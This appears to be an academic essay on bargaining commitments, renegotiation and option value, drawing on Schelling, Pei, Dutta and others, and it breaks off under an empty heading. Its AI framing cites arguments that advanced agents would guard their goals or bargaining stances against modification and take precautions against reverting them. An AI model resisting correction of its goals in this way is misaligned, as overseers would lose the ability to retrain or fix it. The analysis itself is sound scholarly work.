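# Renegotiation and the value of staying flexible as limits on irrevocable bargaining commitments

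## Why bargainers tie their hands, and what guarding a stance like a goal would mean

Bargaining theory studies situations in which parties can gain by agreeing but disagree about which agreement to make. A buyer and a seller may both prefer a sale to no sale, but each would like a better price. In this field, a commitment is a restriction that a party puts on its own later choices. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that such restrictions often help the party that accepts them, even though they only take options away. His argument now appears in discussions of how advanced AI systems would deal with one another and with people. The open question is whether a capable agent would want bargaining commitments that nothing can undo, or would rather keep some room to revise or renegotiate them.

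### How losing an option can help

Suppose two people may divide $100, but get nothing unless they agree. Each would rather have $30 than nothing. Whatever split they discuss, at least one of them would accept less, and the other knows it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, concluded that the logic of such a situation does not determine a split, so he looked to the bargainers' tactics to explain the outcome. If one person can make it impossible for themselves to accept less than $80, the other has to choose between $20 and nothing.

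His example is a house that is worth $20,000 to the buyer. The buyer could announce that he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,500 would now cost him $21,500 in all, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. He shows the seller the bet. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer gets his price simply by making some of his own options worse.

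The game of Chicken has the same structure. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. The payoffs in the table are illustrative, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

An equilibrium is a combination of choices, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver drives on and the other swerves, and a third in which both randomise. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves, and the payoffs do not determine which they will reach. But if one driver visibly speeds up until he cannot stop, the other must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so he swerves. Dividing the $100 has many more equilibria, because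 if one party will take no less than $80, the other can do no better than accept $20, and the same holds for any other split. In both games, a party can use commitment to pick the equilibrium it prefers.

A threat is credible if the party making it would have reason to carry it out when the time came. "Give me $80 or I walk away" is not credible from someone who prefers $30 to nothing. Schelling was mostly interested in threats that are not credible on their own, because commitment can make them credible. The threatener has no incentive to carry out such a threat, but it may well have an incentive to bind itself to doing so, since a threat that works never has to be carried out. A visible loophole undermines the commitment, because the other side will expect the threatener to use it.

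A commitment helps a bargainer only if the other party sees and understands it. Otherwise, in Schelling's words, it is "a needless surrender of flexibility". If both parties bind themselves to incompatible demands, neither gets anything. Binding devices are also hard to find. Schelling mentions union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the officials could not accept less even if they wanted to, and governments that negotiate under a law the legislature will not reconvene in time to change. He warned that an observer can seldom tell whether such a tactic is deliberate. He thought people and nations had no simple, universal way to commit themselves, so the subject was mainly about who can commit, how, and how convincingly.

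A 2026 essay, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, starts from the premise that advanced AIs might make credible commitments that humans cannot. Its examples include further training that writes a commitment into a system, interpretability tools (methods for working out what a model is doing from its internals) that let the other side check the commitment, and delegation to a successor system. *When will AI surpass us at being limited?* (Grace, 2026) gives a reason to expect the opposite. Committing means cutting off options, so a creature powerful enough to break any barrier and any promise would find it harder. Both points could hold for one system. If it had better tools than any human both for making binding commitments and for escaping them, it would have to address its ability to escape before anyone believed its commitments.

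### From tied hands to guarded stances

That is roughly where the claim about guarding comes from. An agent's bargaining stance is its standing policy on what it demands, what it accepts and what it does if talks fail. The claim runs as follows:

1. A credible commitment to a favourable stance pays.
2. A commitment is credible only so far as it resists later revision.
3. An agent that can shape itself or its successors therefore has reason to protect its stance from change, as it has reason to protect its goals.

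Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) come close to stating this whole claim in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can rewrite its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent values them. In their negotiation example, two agents must split $100, and one has a utility function that makes any share under 80 percent enormously bad for it. The other will likely concede the $80, but two agents built this way get nothing. Miller et al. add that others will trust a change of values less if another change could easily erase it, which is the second step of the claim. They also predict that an AGI that has changed its values would spend resources on precautions against reverting, which is most of the third step.

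They also give two exceptions to the argument. An agent so powerful that it need not care how others treat it has no such reason to alter itself. Neither does an agent whose utility function others cannot observe even in part, because they cannot be influenced by a change they do not see.

### What the goal-guarding argument covers

The comparison with goals draws on Omohundro's argument in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He explained in a lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that the best way to maximise your utility is to maximise that utility and not some other one, which is close to a tautology. If a malicious arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would then work against everything it had valued before.

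Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the name goal-content integrity to the idea that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to act to realise them in the future if it still has them. The agent uses its present goal to compare a future in which it keeps that goal with one in which it has a different goal. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that wants paperclips and considers switching to thumbtacks. It will choose the goal that leads to more paperclips, which will probably be the old one. For the same reason, an agent that judges by its present goals has no reason to swap them for something easier to achieve, a worry about highly intelligent systems that Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) raise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

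Bostrom restricts the argument to final goals, the things an agent values for their own sake. Subgoals are only means to those ends, and he expects an intelligent agent to change them routinely as it learns.

There are exceptions even for final goals, and some involve bargaining. In the lecture, Omohundro described an agent that adds to its utility function a preference for retribution, even at a loss to itself, and reveals this to deter others from harming it. He credited the example to Carl Shulman. Bostrom suggests that an agent might adopt honouring its earlier commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, because otherwise it would miss deals with partners who could not trust it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that systems may change their goals under pressure, though usually only when much is at stake. A defeated military system will prefer a modification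 that preserves some of its goals to complete destruction, and a very poor system might accept payment for adopting the goal of promoting a marketer's products.

A bargaining stance could fall on either side of Bostrom's line between means and goals. If the agent follows the stance because it expects good deals from it, the stance is a means, and the agent should drop it on learning that another would do better. If the agent has come to value the stance for its own sake, the stance is one of its goals, and the goal-guarding argument applies directly. The claim that an agent would guard its stance like a goal assumes that it would come to protect a stance it adopted as a means. Whether it would, particularly if it designs its own successor, is a separate question.

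Guarding a stance in this way goes further than hard bargaining, since a hard bargainer can open high, concede slowly and still change its mind later. An agent that guarded its stance would keep it even after learning that a different one would now serve its final goals better. It would resist arguments and edits aimed at changing the stance, and it would choose or train successors that shared it. An agent protects a goal because changing it would lead the agent to act worse, as judged by its present goals. It would guard a stance for a different reason: other parties who foresee a change will decline to give way, even though the change may well lead the agent to act better at the time it is made.

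### The counterclaim

The counterclaim is that rational agents mostly prefer commitments they can condition, revise or renegotiate. Two independent arguments support it, and the house example illustrates both. Suppose that after the buyer has made his bet, somebody else offers the seller $17,000. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, so he would willingly pay $17,100 for it. But the $5,000 forfeit would raise his total cost to $22,100, so he loses the house.

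Had the buyer put off the bet until he knew of the rival offer, he could have bought the house at $17,100 and come out $2,900 ahead. Economists use the term "option value" for what one gains by keeping a choice open until one knows more. Bostrom notes that the standard models measure the value of information as the difference between what an agent can expect from its best decisions with the information and without it, and that this difference is never negative. He also notes that the models assume agents who are not transparent to one another. That assumption matters a great deal here, because commitments work only when the other side can see them. If the seller can tell that the buyer will wait and adjust, the seller can plan around it, for instance by binding himself first. When each party gains by binding itself before the other does, the result can be a commitment race, in which both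 bind themselves too early. Option value is therefore a strong reason for a lone decision-maker to wait, but a bargainer has to weigh it against Schelling's reason for committing.

The buyer might also get out of the bet. The third party wins nothing if the buyer doesn't get the house, so the buyer can offer it $500 to cancel. He then pays $17,600 in all and comes out $2,400 ahead, and the third party has $500 it would not have had. A change that leaves no party worse off and at least one better off is a Pareto improvement. Parties who see such a change have reason to make it, whatever they agreed before.

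Schelling saw that the seller can also use the exit that protects the buyer from a bad commitment, and can use it to undo a good one. When there is no rival offer, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party does better to take the money, and the buyer, once released, loses his advantage. Schelling concluded that if everyone with an interest can join the talks, the range of possible prices is the same as it was before the bet.

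Option value counts against the first step of the claim about guarding, because an agent that commits without knowing enough may lose more than it gains from a better price. Renegotiation casts doubt on a different part of the claim, that the commitment will still hold when someone tests it.

### Four kinds of commitment

An irrevocable commitment is a restriction that one cannot lift, whatever one learns. Schelling describes a purchasing agent whose board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000. The board cannot meet again for several months and the agent cannot exceed his authority, so no argument during the talks can get him to pay more.

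The content of a conditional commitment depends on what the other party does or has committed to. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes an AI, Alice, that bargains through a program, a decision procedure that can read the other side's procedure and respond to it. If Alice can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept her demands, she demands everything. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. A conditional commitment can also be irrevocable. If Alice cannot take her rule back, she can adapt only to the contingencies it covers.

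A party can change a revisable commitment on its own. Schelling imagines a population in which only some people belong to a cult whose oath is absolutely binding. When a seller outside the cult asks for $19,000, everybody knows he is only bargaining and can lower his price whenever he likes.

The parties bound by a renegotiable commitment can replace it, but only if they all agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that work this way. Each program has a default way of playing and a rule for proposing improvements on the outcome the defaults would produce. If all the players' rules return the same Pareto improvement, the program plays its part in the improved outcome. Otherwise, it plays its default.

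Revision and renegotiation both look like flexibility, but a party can revise its demand alone, whereas renegotiation needs everyone's consent. Suppose one party has committed itself to $80 of the $100 and the other has given in. The winner could lower its demand to $50 but has no wish to. Renegotiation cannot change the split either, because any other division leaves one of them worse off, and that party will refuse. Renegotiation can undo a breakdown, though, because both have nothing and would gain from any split that gives each of them something. It can therefore weaken a tough demand indirectly, by removing the breakdown that was supposed to follow if the other side said no.

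It also matters who can grant a release. Schelling points out that when you make a commitment against an adversary, he must not have the power to release you from it, or it will not constrain him. A promise is a commitment to the other party. A borrower who has promised to repay a loan cannot release himself from the promise, but the lender can.

Game theorists call an arrangement "renegotiation-proof" if the parties would not jointly want to replace it at any point it could reach, though definitions vary. The term describes whether an arrangement would survive renegotiation, not whether the parties like renegotiating. An agreed 80–20 split of the $100 can qualify even if both parties detest reopening deals. A bargainer may even look for a renegotiation-proof arrangement because it wants its commitment to hold. In a footnote, Schelling imagines firms that specialise in buying contracts that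 tie bargainers' hands, and whose success depends on "a reputation for never renegotiating". An ordinary third party would release the seller from such a contract for a modest sum. A specialist firm would refuse the same offer because it would lose more in future business than the sum was worth.

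## Two bargainers who can each lock in a demand

Schelling's house buyer gains from his bet partly because the seller hasn't made one too. Suppose instead that two parties who can both commit bargain once over a pie worth 1. Without seeing the other's choice, each either stays flexible or pays a cost c to commit irrevocably to taking the whole pie. Two flexible parties split the pie equally. A committed party takes everything from a flexible one. If both commit, neither can give way, and the pie is destroyed. The table lists the first party's payoff first.

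| | Second party stays flexible | Second party commits |
|---|---|---|
| First party stays flexible | ½, ½ | 0, 1 − c |
| First party commits | 1 − c, 0 | −c, −c |

### Cheap commitment makes collisions likely

If c is below one half, the game has the same structure as Chicken. In two of its equilibria, one party commits and the other stays flexible. These equilibria waste little, but the division is as unequal as possible, and each party wants to be the one who commits. If the parties are in identical positions and cannot settle who gives in, it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which they behave alike, which here means that both randomise.

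Let p be the probability that the other party commits. Staying flexible earns ½ if the other party is flexible and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth (1 − p)/2. Committing earns 1 if the other party is flexible and nothing otherwise, and it costs c either way, so it is worth (1 − p) − c. A party will randomise only if it does equally well from both choices:

(1 − p)/2 = (1 − p) − c, which gives p = 1 − 2c.

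Each party then expects (1 − p)/2, which is just c.

If c = 0.05, each party commits 90% of the time, so they collide in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. One party takes everything in another 18%, and they share the pie in the remaining 1%. Each expects 0.05, a tenth of what each would get if both stayed flexible. On average, collisions waste 0.81 of the pie and making the commitments uses up another 0.09, which leaves 0.10 for the two of them.

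| Cost of committing | Chance that each commits | Chance of a collision | Each party expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98% | 96% | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 81% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 60% | 36% | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 4% | 0.40 |

So in this equilibrium both parties do worse as the cost of commitment, c, falls. When c is close to zero, only a high risk of collision can deter a party from committing. Once c exceeds ½, staying flexible is better whatever the other party does, because committing earns less than ½ against a flexible party and less than zero against a committed one. This advantage doesn't come from waiting for information, since neither party learns anything in the game.

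Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, reached the same pair of results. When irrevocable commitments carry a small cost, the only symmetric equilibrium brings disagreement with high probability, and in the two equilibria where neither party randomises, one party gets the whole surplus. This happens even though both parties know how much there is to divide, know that the other is rational, and can make side-payments. Ellingsen and Miettinen concluded that the only viable alternative to costly conflict is a very unequal relationship, in which one party has authority over the other.

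The game lets the parties commit to moderate demands such as 60% or 70%, but they have no reason to, at least when they meet only once. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, gives a short version of Ellingsen and Miettinen's argument. A party gains nothing by committing to half or less, because a flexible party does at least as well and avoids c. Committing to 70% is worse than a weighted coin toss in which the party commits to everything with probability 0.7 and stays flexible with probability 0.3. With c = 0.05, committing to 70% earns 0.65 against a flexible opponent, while the coin toss earns 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.815. Against an opponent committed to more than half, the 70% demand loses 0.05 and the coin toss loses at most 0.035. The coin toss is better in both cases, and the same comparison works for any other demand between a half and the whole.

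This is not enough to support the counterclaim. Irrevocable commitment is disastrous for the pair, but neither party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Both would prefer a ban on committing, or a tax that raised c above one half. Without either, rational parties commit nine times out of ten.

### Commitments that might fail

Real commitments do not always hold. Crawford (1982) was the first to model Schelling's idea formally, and he made the strength of the commitments uncertain. In his model, as *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes it, both parties announce demands. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each party decides whether to stick to its own or accept what the other has offered. Backing down carries a cost, which is either zero or more than the whole pie is worth, and each party learns its own cost only after making its demand. Crawford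 showed that disagreement can still occur, and that some risk of it is unavoidable when high costs are unlikely.

That last part is surprising, because even commitments that will probably fail cause conflict. The arithmetic is easiest in a variant that Dutta analyses, in which both parties learn both costs before deciding whether to back down. Suppose they planned to split the pie equally, and each has a 20% chance of a cost so high that it can't back down. One of them demands nearly everything instead.

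- With probability 0.80 it turns out to be free to retreat, so it can still accept the half on offer.
- With probability 0.16 it can't retreat but the other party can, so the other party gives in and it gets nearly 1.
- With probability 0.04 neither can retreat, and it gets nothing.

On average it gets at least about 0.56, more than the 0.50 it would have had from the equal split. The other party has the same incentive. Dutta shows that whenever the chance of a high cost is below one half, every equilibrium of this variant carries some risk of disagreement. Committing is attractive partly because the party can probably back out, so it risks little by trying. Dutta also reworked Crawford's version, in which the costs stay private, and found an equilibrium with disagreement at every probability of a high cost. In that equilibrium, the parties almost certainly lose the pie when the probability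 is close enough to 1.

Ellingsen and Miettinen revisited the question in a 2008 article. As Dutta describes it, each party has a commitment device that works with some fixed probability, independently of the other's. Both parties end up demanding the entire surplus. If each device works with probability q, both commitments hold with probability q², in which case the parties get nothing.

Dutta disputes how general this result is. In a further version of the model, the cost of backing down can range from zero to more than the pie is worth, and each party sees both costs with a little noise before deciding whether to stick to its demand. If the same unknown cost applies to both parties, they never disagree. If the costs are independent and high ones are likely enough, disagreement again disappears and an equal split is an equilibrium. (The exact condition is that the costs be at least as high,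 in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, as costs spread evenly from zero to the size of the pie.) A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain by conceding, so the opponent is more likely to stick. This gives each party a reason to ask for less, which is missing from Ellingsen and Miettinen's model because their commitment devices are equally likely to hold whatever anyone has demanded.

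The disagreement is therefore about whether a party's resolve depends on how much the other side has left it. An agent that guarded its stance as it would a goal would be closer to Ellingsen and Miettinen's device, and two such agents have no protection against each other's greed.

Adding more parties can help if a deal doesn't need everyone's consent. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players declare that they will reject any proposal that gives them less than some threshold, and each declaration binds with a fixed probability. An inefficient equilibrium always exists when agreement must be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule, presumably because the others can go ahead without a player who has asked for too much. Two bargainers don't have that option, since any deal between them needs both to agree.

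### Backing down at a known price

Some commitments can be revoked at a predictable cost. A union leader who accepts less than he publicly demanded may lose his job, for example, and everybody may know roughly how likely that is. Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, studied such partial commitments. Under certain assumptions about the costs, the game has one equilibrium, and a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of revoking, meaning the extra cost of conceding slightly more.

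Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, points out that Muthoo's model implicitly lets the parties renegotiate endlessly after their opening demands. The party that would lose more by backing down still has an advantage in the new talks, because both parties take that loss into account when they settle.

Dutta's own model goes to the other extreme and allows no new offers after the opening demands. Suppose that conceding an amount d costs the first party k₁d and the second party k₂d. The equilibria without randomising are exactly the divisions that use up the whole pie and in which the ratio of the second party's share to the first's lies between k₂/(1 + k₁) and (1 + k₂)/k₁. If k₁ and k₂ are both 1, either party can get from a third to two thirds of the pie. If k₁ rises to 3 while k₂ stays at 1, the first party gets between 60% and 80%. If both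 rise to 9, the range for either party shrinks to roughly 47% to 53%.

The extreme divisions fail because the party with the small share would get too little from backing down to cover the cost of doing so. Suppose both costs are again 1 and the parties are about to settle on 80–20. The second party raises its demand from 0.2 to 0.5, so the demands now exceed the pie by 0.3. It will not back down, because it would get 0.2 and pay 0.3. The first party can accept 0.5, pay 0.3 and keep 0.2, whereas a stalemate would give it nothing. It therefore concedes, and the second party's share rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

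Neither party incurs the cost of backing down in these equilibria, because both foresee the concessions and make compatible demands. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, say that when the parties know the costs of revoking and choose whether to do so, commitment typically changes who gets what but wastes nothing. One exception is Leventoglu and Tarar (2005), whose results Dutta summarises. They modelled the haggling that follows incompatible demands round by round, and found that the outcome is fully efficient only in the limit as the parties become perfectly patient.

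None of this makes flexibility attractive to a bargainer, who does better the more it would lose by backing down. But the result depends on backing down being possible at some finite loss, and on both sides knowing how large that loss is.

Some of the waste returns when bargaining continues over time. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen 2014), commitments lapse at random, and a party whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first, and agreement is delayed. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta 2023) lets the parties make fresh demands after every stalemate. Suppose that conceding costs each party three times the amount conceded, and that each values a deal one round later at 90% of the same deal now. Dutta's conditions then allow an equilibrium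 in which the parties fail to agree for eight rounds and split the pie equally in the ninth, when each half is worth only about 22% of the whole pie's value in the first round.

Renegotiation removes that delay, at least by assumption. Dutta models bargainers who know each other well by requiring that no path still open to them in an equilibrium be better for both than another path in the same equilibrium. Such bargainers always agree at once when conceding is possible but penalized. If conceding is impossible, however, permanent stalemate also meets this requirement, because both parties expect to get nothing at every point and the equilibrium contains no better path.

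In the laboratory, people who can make irrevocable commitments make milder demands than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide €12. One person proposed a division and the other could refuse it, in which case the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first commit to a minimum share. A self-interested responder should commit to €10, but the responders committed to about half or little more. When both people could commit, their agreements were even closer to an equal split. In the late rounds of both versions, pairs lost almost none of the money, whereas pairs who couldn't commit still lost a good deal to refusals.

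Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain these results best. If they are right, the experiment gives little reason to expect the same restraint from a bargainer without those motives. Unlike in the game at the start of this section, committing was free and the proposer could still claim whatever the commitments left over. Chlaß and Miettinen also report an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose how expensive it would be to back down. Proposers conceded more to responders who had made backing down too expensive to consider, yet many responders chose a cost low enough that they could still give in. The counterclaim predicts this preference for revocable commitment, though here the responders who showed it received smaller concessions.

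### When each deal becomes the next starting point

Business partners and legislators bargain repeatedly, and one agreement tends to become the precedent for the next. Pei builds this into the commit-or-stay-flexible game. In every period, two players divide a new pie, which they can't store. Each player either stays flexible or pays c to commit to a share between one half and the whole. If only one commits, that player gets the share it demanded and the flexible player gets the rest. If both commit, their demands are compatible only when each is one half, and otherwise that period's pie is destroyed.

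If both are flexible, they divide the pie according to the status quo, which is the division from the last period in which they did not collide. Taking the whole pie today therefore gives a player a claim to the whole pie tomorrow. Pei studies Markov perfect equilibria, in which the players' behaviour depends on the current status quo and not on how they reached it, so they cannot punish a player for past conduct itself.

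In Pei's benchmark, Proposition 1, the status quo changes for reasons outside the players' control. A player's actions today then have no effect on tomorrow, so each period is a one-off game again. Nobody commits to less than the whole pie, and the players' average payoffs add up to at most 1. They would do better by splitting the pie evenly, because Pei assumes each extra slice is worth less to a player than the one before. If a share is worth its square root, for example, two equal halves are worth about 1.41 in total.

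Theorem 1 covers the case where the players' own deals set the status quo. If both players start with a positive status quo share, are patient enough, and face a low enough commitment cost c, there are equilibria in which both commit to one half in almost all periods. As patience grows and c shrinks, their payoffs approach those of an equal division with no waste.

Pei also shows that these equilibria are asymptotically renegotiation-proof. This means that as the players become patient and the cost of commitment becomes small, their expected payoffs from the current period and from the whole future both come arbitrarily close to the Pareto frontier (the outcomes that leave no room for a Pareto improvement). This must hold at every possible status quo, including those the players would never reach. The definition needs both conditions because two players who took turns having the whole pie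 would waste nothing in any single period, but over time both would prefer to have half each. The definition is based on the idea that players can't credibly threaten to burn much of the pie, and will move to a better arrangement if the gains are large. It is neither stronger nor weaker than Farrell and Maskin's better-known 1989 definitions.

Patient players commit to one half, though nobody does in the one-off game, because they have a precedent to protect. Suppose the status quo is an even split and the other player is nearly certain to commit to one half. Staying flexible then usually yields the same half and saves c, but if the other player demands everything, the flexible player loses both today's pie and the precedent, and can expect nothing from then on. For a patient player, that loss is so large that even a tiny chance of it justifies committing in every period, despite c. Demanding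 everything yields a very large gain against a flexible opponent, but against a committed one it only destroys a pie and leaves the precedent unchanged. Each player is flexible so rarely that demanding everything is worth no more than a safe half.

Pei notes that the theorem also holds if every slice is worth the same, as in the one-off game, so the same numbers can be used for both games. The table gives a solution to his equations when c = 0.05, players value next period's payoff at 99% of today's, and the initial status quo is an even split. The last column gives a second solution.

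| | One-off game | Repeated game, Pei's equilibrium | Repeated game, second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each demands everything | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Each commits to one half | never | 98.9% | 10% |
| Each stays flexible | 10% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Chance of a collision | 81% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Average payoff to each | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0006 |

In Pei's equilibrium the players share nearly all of the surplus, apart from the cost of the commitments they keep making. The precedent of an even split breaks down only about once in 45,000 periods, when one player demands everything while the other happens to be flexible. Fear of that event keeps demands moderate even when the players can renegotiate, because the player who has just gained the precedent would refuse to give it back.

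The theorem establishes only that good equilibria exist. In the second solution, the same players with the same costs could also collide 99% of the time and do far worse than in the one-off game. Pei describes another inefficient pattern, in which a player whose status quo share has reached the whole pie can expect almost nothing from it, because both players then keep committing to demand the whole pie. His renegotiation requirement excludes such outcomes by assuming that players who see a much better equilibrium will switch to it. That assumption is plausible for players who can talk before each period, but the model doesn't include such talks, so it can't show that they would succeed.

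Pei's result supports only part of the counterclaim. Greedy commitments nearly disappear, even though players could make them in every period. But each player still commits 99% of the time, more often than in the one-off game, because staying flexible has become so dangerous. Each commitment also binds for only one period, after which both players choose again, so the model does not cover the case where a player can fix one demand permanently.

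The timing of renegotiation also matters. Pei's players can renegotiate at the start of a period, before they commit. He assumes that backing down after committing is too costly or impossible, so the pie is lost when their demands are incompatible. Suppose instead that two committed parties in the one-off game could withdraw their demands and split the pie equally. With c = 0.05, each would end up with 0.45 instead of losing 0.05. But committing would then be better than staying flexible whatever the other party did. It would yield 0.95 rather than 0.50 against a flexible party, and 0.45 rather than nothing against a committed one. Both parties would demand everything every time and then renegotiate, which would save the pie but leave neither with any reason to moderate its demand.

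## A negotiator whose contract can be rewritten

Two bargainers who have locked in incompatible demands need each other's consent to escape. But if a bargainer has committed through a contract with somebody else, its signers can undo it without asking the opponent. Schelling's house buyer was in this position, since he and the third party could cancel their bet without the seller's agreement.

Economists call a common version of this arrangement strategic delegation. A party, the principal, hires a delegate to negotiate under a contract that makes the delegate tougher than the principal would be. The other side sees that the delegate would lose by conceding, and gives way. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* analyses a seller who works through an intermediary. If the contract has no effect on the buyer, the seller does best to pay a commission that rises linearly with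 the price. If the contract can commit her, she can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying a commission only above it.

### A fine that both signatories would rather waive

Suppose a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to split a pie of 100. The responder has hired a delegate, who earns 5% of the responder's share but owes the responder a fine of 50 for accepting less than 80.

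If the contract is binding, the delegate refuses an offer of 10, because accepting would earn it a commission of 0.5 and cost it a fine of 50. It would also refuse 79, where the commission is 3.95. A proposer who has seen the contract therefore offers 80 and gets 20, since it would get nothing by offering less. The principal keeps 76, and the delegate earns 4 and pays no fine.

Now suppose the principal and the delegate can rewrite the contract after they hear the offer, and the proposer offers 10. Under the existing terms, the delegate refuses and both get nothing. If the principal waives the fine, the delegate accepts, and they get 9.5 and 0.5. The fine would only have moved money between them, so waiving it gains the pair 10. They would also waive it for an offer of 1. A proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible, and the threat fails. Unlike the seller in the house example,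 who had to pay the third party to release the buyer, the proposer only has to make a low offer and wait.

Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, give the general argument. A contract with a third party changes the outcome of a game only by making someone act, at some point, against the joint interest of its two signers, as the delegate does when it refuses 10. The signers must expect never to reach that point, or they would have signed a better contract. If the other side takes them there anyway, they have a reason to rewrite it. So when the contract can depend on everything that happens and nothing hinders renegotiation, only subgame-perfect outcomes survive, and the responder could have had the same outcome without a delegate. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, every party would want to carry out its plan at every point of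 the game, including points never reached.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, had already reached this result for a firm trying to keep a competitor out of its market. The firm signs a contract with its workers that would lead it to produce so much after the competitor entered that entry would be unprofitable. Dewatripont assumes that the firm and its workers cannot commit to refusing changes that would benefit them both after entry. If they also have the same information, the contract does not deter entry, because they would agree to cut output once the competitor arrived.

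Renegotiation is a weakness of contracts in particular. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* contrasts them with capital investment, another way for a firm to commit itself. A firm and its lender can quickly change the terms of a loan by agreement, but they can't undo the building of a factory that way.

### When the principal cannot see the offer

So far the principal has known what the proposer offered. But in Gerratana and Koçkesen's model, whichever signatory stays out of the bargaining never learns what the first mover did, so the contract can depend only on the other signatory's reply.

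A fine for accepting less than 80 is then impossible, because the principal can't tell which offers were below 80. But another contract has the same effect. The delegate keeps whatever it wins, pays the principal 80 if it makes any deal at all, and pays nothing if it makes none. The delegate would lose 70 by accepting an offer of 10, so it refuses. It breaks even on an offer of 80, and we can suppose that it accepts. If the proposer tries an offer of 10, renegotiation goes as follows:

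1. The delegate asks the principal to take 5 instead of 80. If the offer really is 10, each of them would gain 5.
2. The principal can't check. A delegate with an offer of 80 in hand would have even more reason to ask, because it would keep 75 instead of breaking even.
3. The request is therefore no proof of a low offer. A principal that expected the proposer to offer 80 can go on believing that it did, and says no.
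4. Without the waiver, the delegate turns down the 10.
5. The proposer foresees the refusal and offers 80, as the principal expected.

The delegate can't get around this by rewording the request, because any payment it could afford out of 10 is one it would gladly make out of 80.

If the principal agrees to the request, it gets 5 for certain. If it refuses, it gets 80 when the offer was 80 and nothing when the offer was 10. It should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance that the offer was 80 is more than 5/80, or about 6%. The protection is much weaker against offers just below 80. Suppose the proposer offers 79 and the delegate asks to pay 78. The principal should now refuse only if it is more than 97.5% sure that the offer was 80. But a proposer who tries this gains 1 if the principal agrees and loses 20 if it refuses.

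The threat works only because the principal expects it to work. If the principal expected low offers, it would agree to the waiver, and the proposer could keep making them. Gerratana and Koçkesen prove that in a take-it-or-leave-it game of this kind, renegotiable contracts can support every possible offer as an equilibrium outcome. So private information makes a tough stance possible, but it doesn't guarantee the responder a high offer.

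Gerratana and Koçkesen's results survive, with minor modifications, when the principal's beliefs must take into account which delegates would make a given request. If a request makes sense only for a delegate with a low offer, the principal must treat it as evidence of a low offer. But the result does require the offer to stay unverifiable for good. If a record of the offer will eventually reach the principal, the two can agree that the delegate pays 5 if the record shows 10, and 80 otherwise. The principal then runs no risk by agreeing, so the threat fails again.

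Even permanent ignorance doesn't protect every threat. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's counterexample, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different venues. One chooses first, and the other sees that choice before deciding where to go. The second person gets 0 if the two end up apart, 1 if they meet at the first person's favourite venue, and more if they meet at the second person's own. The second person wants to threaten to go to their own favourite whatever the first person does, so they sign a contract with a third party that makes any other choice expensive.

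Suppose the first person ignores the threat. The second person would now rather join the first person, and offers the third party 0.5 more than the agreed fee, wherever the second person goes. The third party hasn't seen the first person's choice, but it expected the second person to go to the same place whatever that choice was, so it expected the same fee. The extra 0.5 is a gain in every case, so it agrees.

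In the pie game, the principal's income depended on whether the delegate made a deal, so a request for a waiver might have been a trick. When the threat is to take the same action whatever the other side does, the uninformed party has no reason for suspicion. Private information therefore does not protect this simplest kind of stance from renegotiation if the action would ever hurt the pair that signed the contract.

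Dewatripont's firm benefits from private information in a similar way. As Gerratana and Koçkesen describe the model, the workers' union proposes new terms after the competitor has decided whether to enter, and by then the firm has learned something about its own payoffs that the union doesn't know. An offer that would persuade the firm to cut output in one situation may also attract it in another where the union would lose. Dewatripont shows that the threat of excessive production can then survive renegotiation, because output cuts may not be incentive compatible, meaning that the firm may have a reason to misrepresent what it knows. He points out that unequal information usually hurts the parties to a contract when they want to share risks, but can help them when they want to commit against an outsider.

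A principal that could see the offers would waive the fine every time, and proposers would know it, so the principal may do better by arranging never to see them. This is a problem for the counterclaim, whose argument from option value assumes that a rational agent wants information.

### When the opponent cannot see the contract

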